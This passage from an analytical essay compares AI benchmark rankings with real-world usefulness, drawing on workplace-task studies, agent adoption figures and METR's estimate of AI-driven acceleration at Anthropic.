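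Tests based on real work also sometimes rank different models first. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, the reverse of Epoch AI's result. But they also found Astra bad at software engineering. Its first place came from other fields, which could easily mislead someone buying a coding model.

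### Scores and use have risen together

Over longer periods, higher scores have come with more useful models. When the Remote Labor Index came out, the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The best score was about 4 per cent in February 2026 and 15.8 per cent by the summer, though stronger harnesses account for some of the rise. In February, an Epoch AI researcher tried to hand his own tasks to AI, but it failed all of them. By October, Epoch AI had partly automated one step of its daily work.

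Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) at MIT FutureTech reached a similar conclusion in a much larger study. They collected more than 17,000 evaluations from workers who judged AI output on over 3,000 text-based tasks from their own occupations. They found that performance was high and improving rapidly across a wide range of tasks, rather than jumping suddenly in a few. Like the benchmarks, the study covered separate tasks, not whole jobs.

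People have also started to give agents more work. OpenAI estimates that in May 2026, more than 70 per cent of Codex users asked for at least one task that would take a person over an hour. The number of individual users who aren't developers had grown 137-fold since August 2025. Cloutier and colleagues credit Claude Code with helping to add more than $65 billion to Anthropic's annual revenue rate since May 2025. Companies and individuals probably wouldn't keep paying that much for tools that didn't help them.

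But growth in use doesn't measure how much more work gets done. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as much AI in November as in July and changed far more lines of code, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. Experiments need computing power as well as code, so a shortage of chips could explain this. The experiments may also have become larger or better, which counting them doesn't measure.

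METR's assessment of Anthropic is more favourable. The company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and METR measured the improvement with benchmarks of clearly defined tasks. It is therefore evidence that AI helps a laboratory raise benchmark scores. That work is useful to Anthropic but may not resemble the work its customers do.

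Scores can reflect these gains over time and still be poor predictors of which rival model is more useful. Successive generations of models have differed by tens of points on the same benchmark, enough to outweigh differences in harness, task mix and grading. Models available at the same time often differ by only a few points, so any of these factors can reverse their order. An open model that scores 30 points more than its predecessor is very likely to be more useful than that predecessor, but it may well be less useful than a closed rival that it beats by 3 points.

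METR's first trial and OpenAI's internal figures both cover closed models. Cloutier and colleagues, writing about open models, think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's products successful, but that hardly anyone used DeepSeek's R1 for valuable work in early 2025. They also report that by August 2026, Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's developer service at the end of March. This shows real demand, but token counts include failed work as well as finished work.
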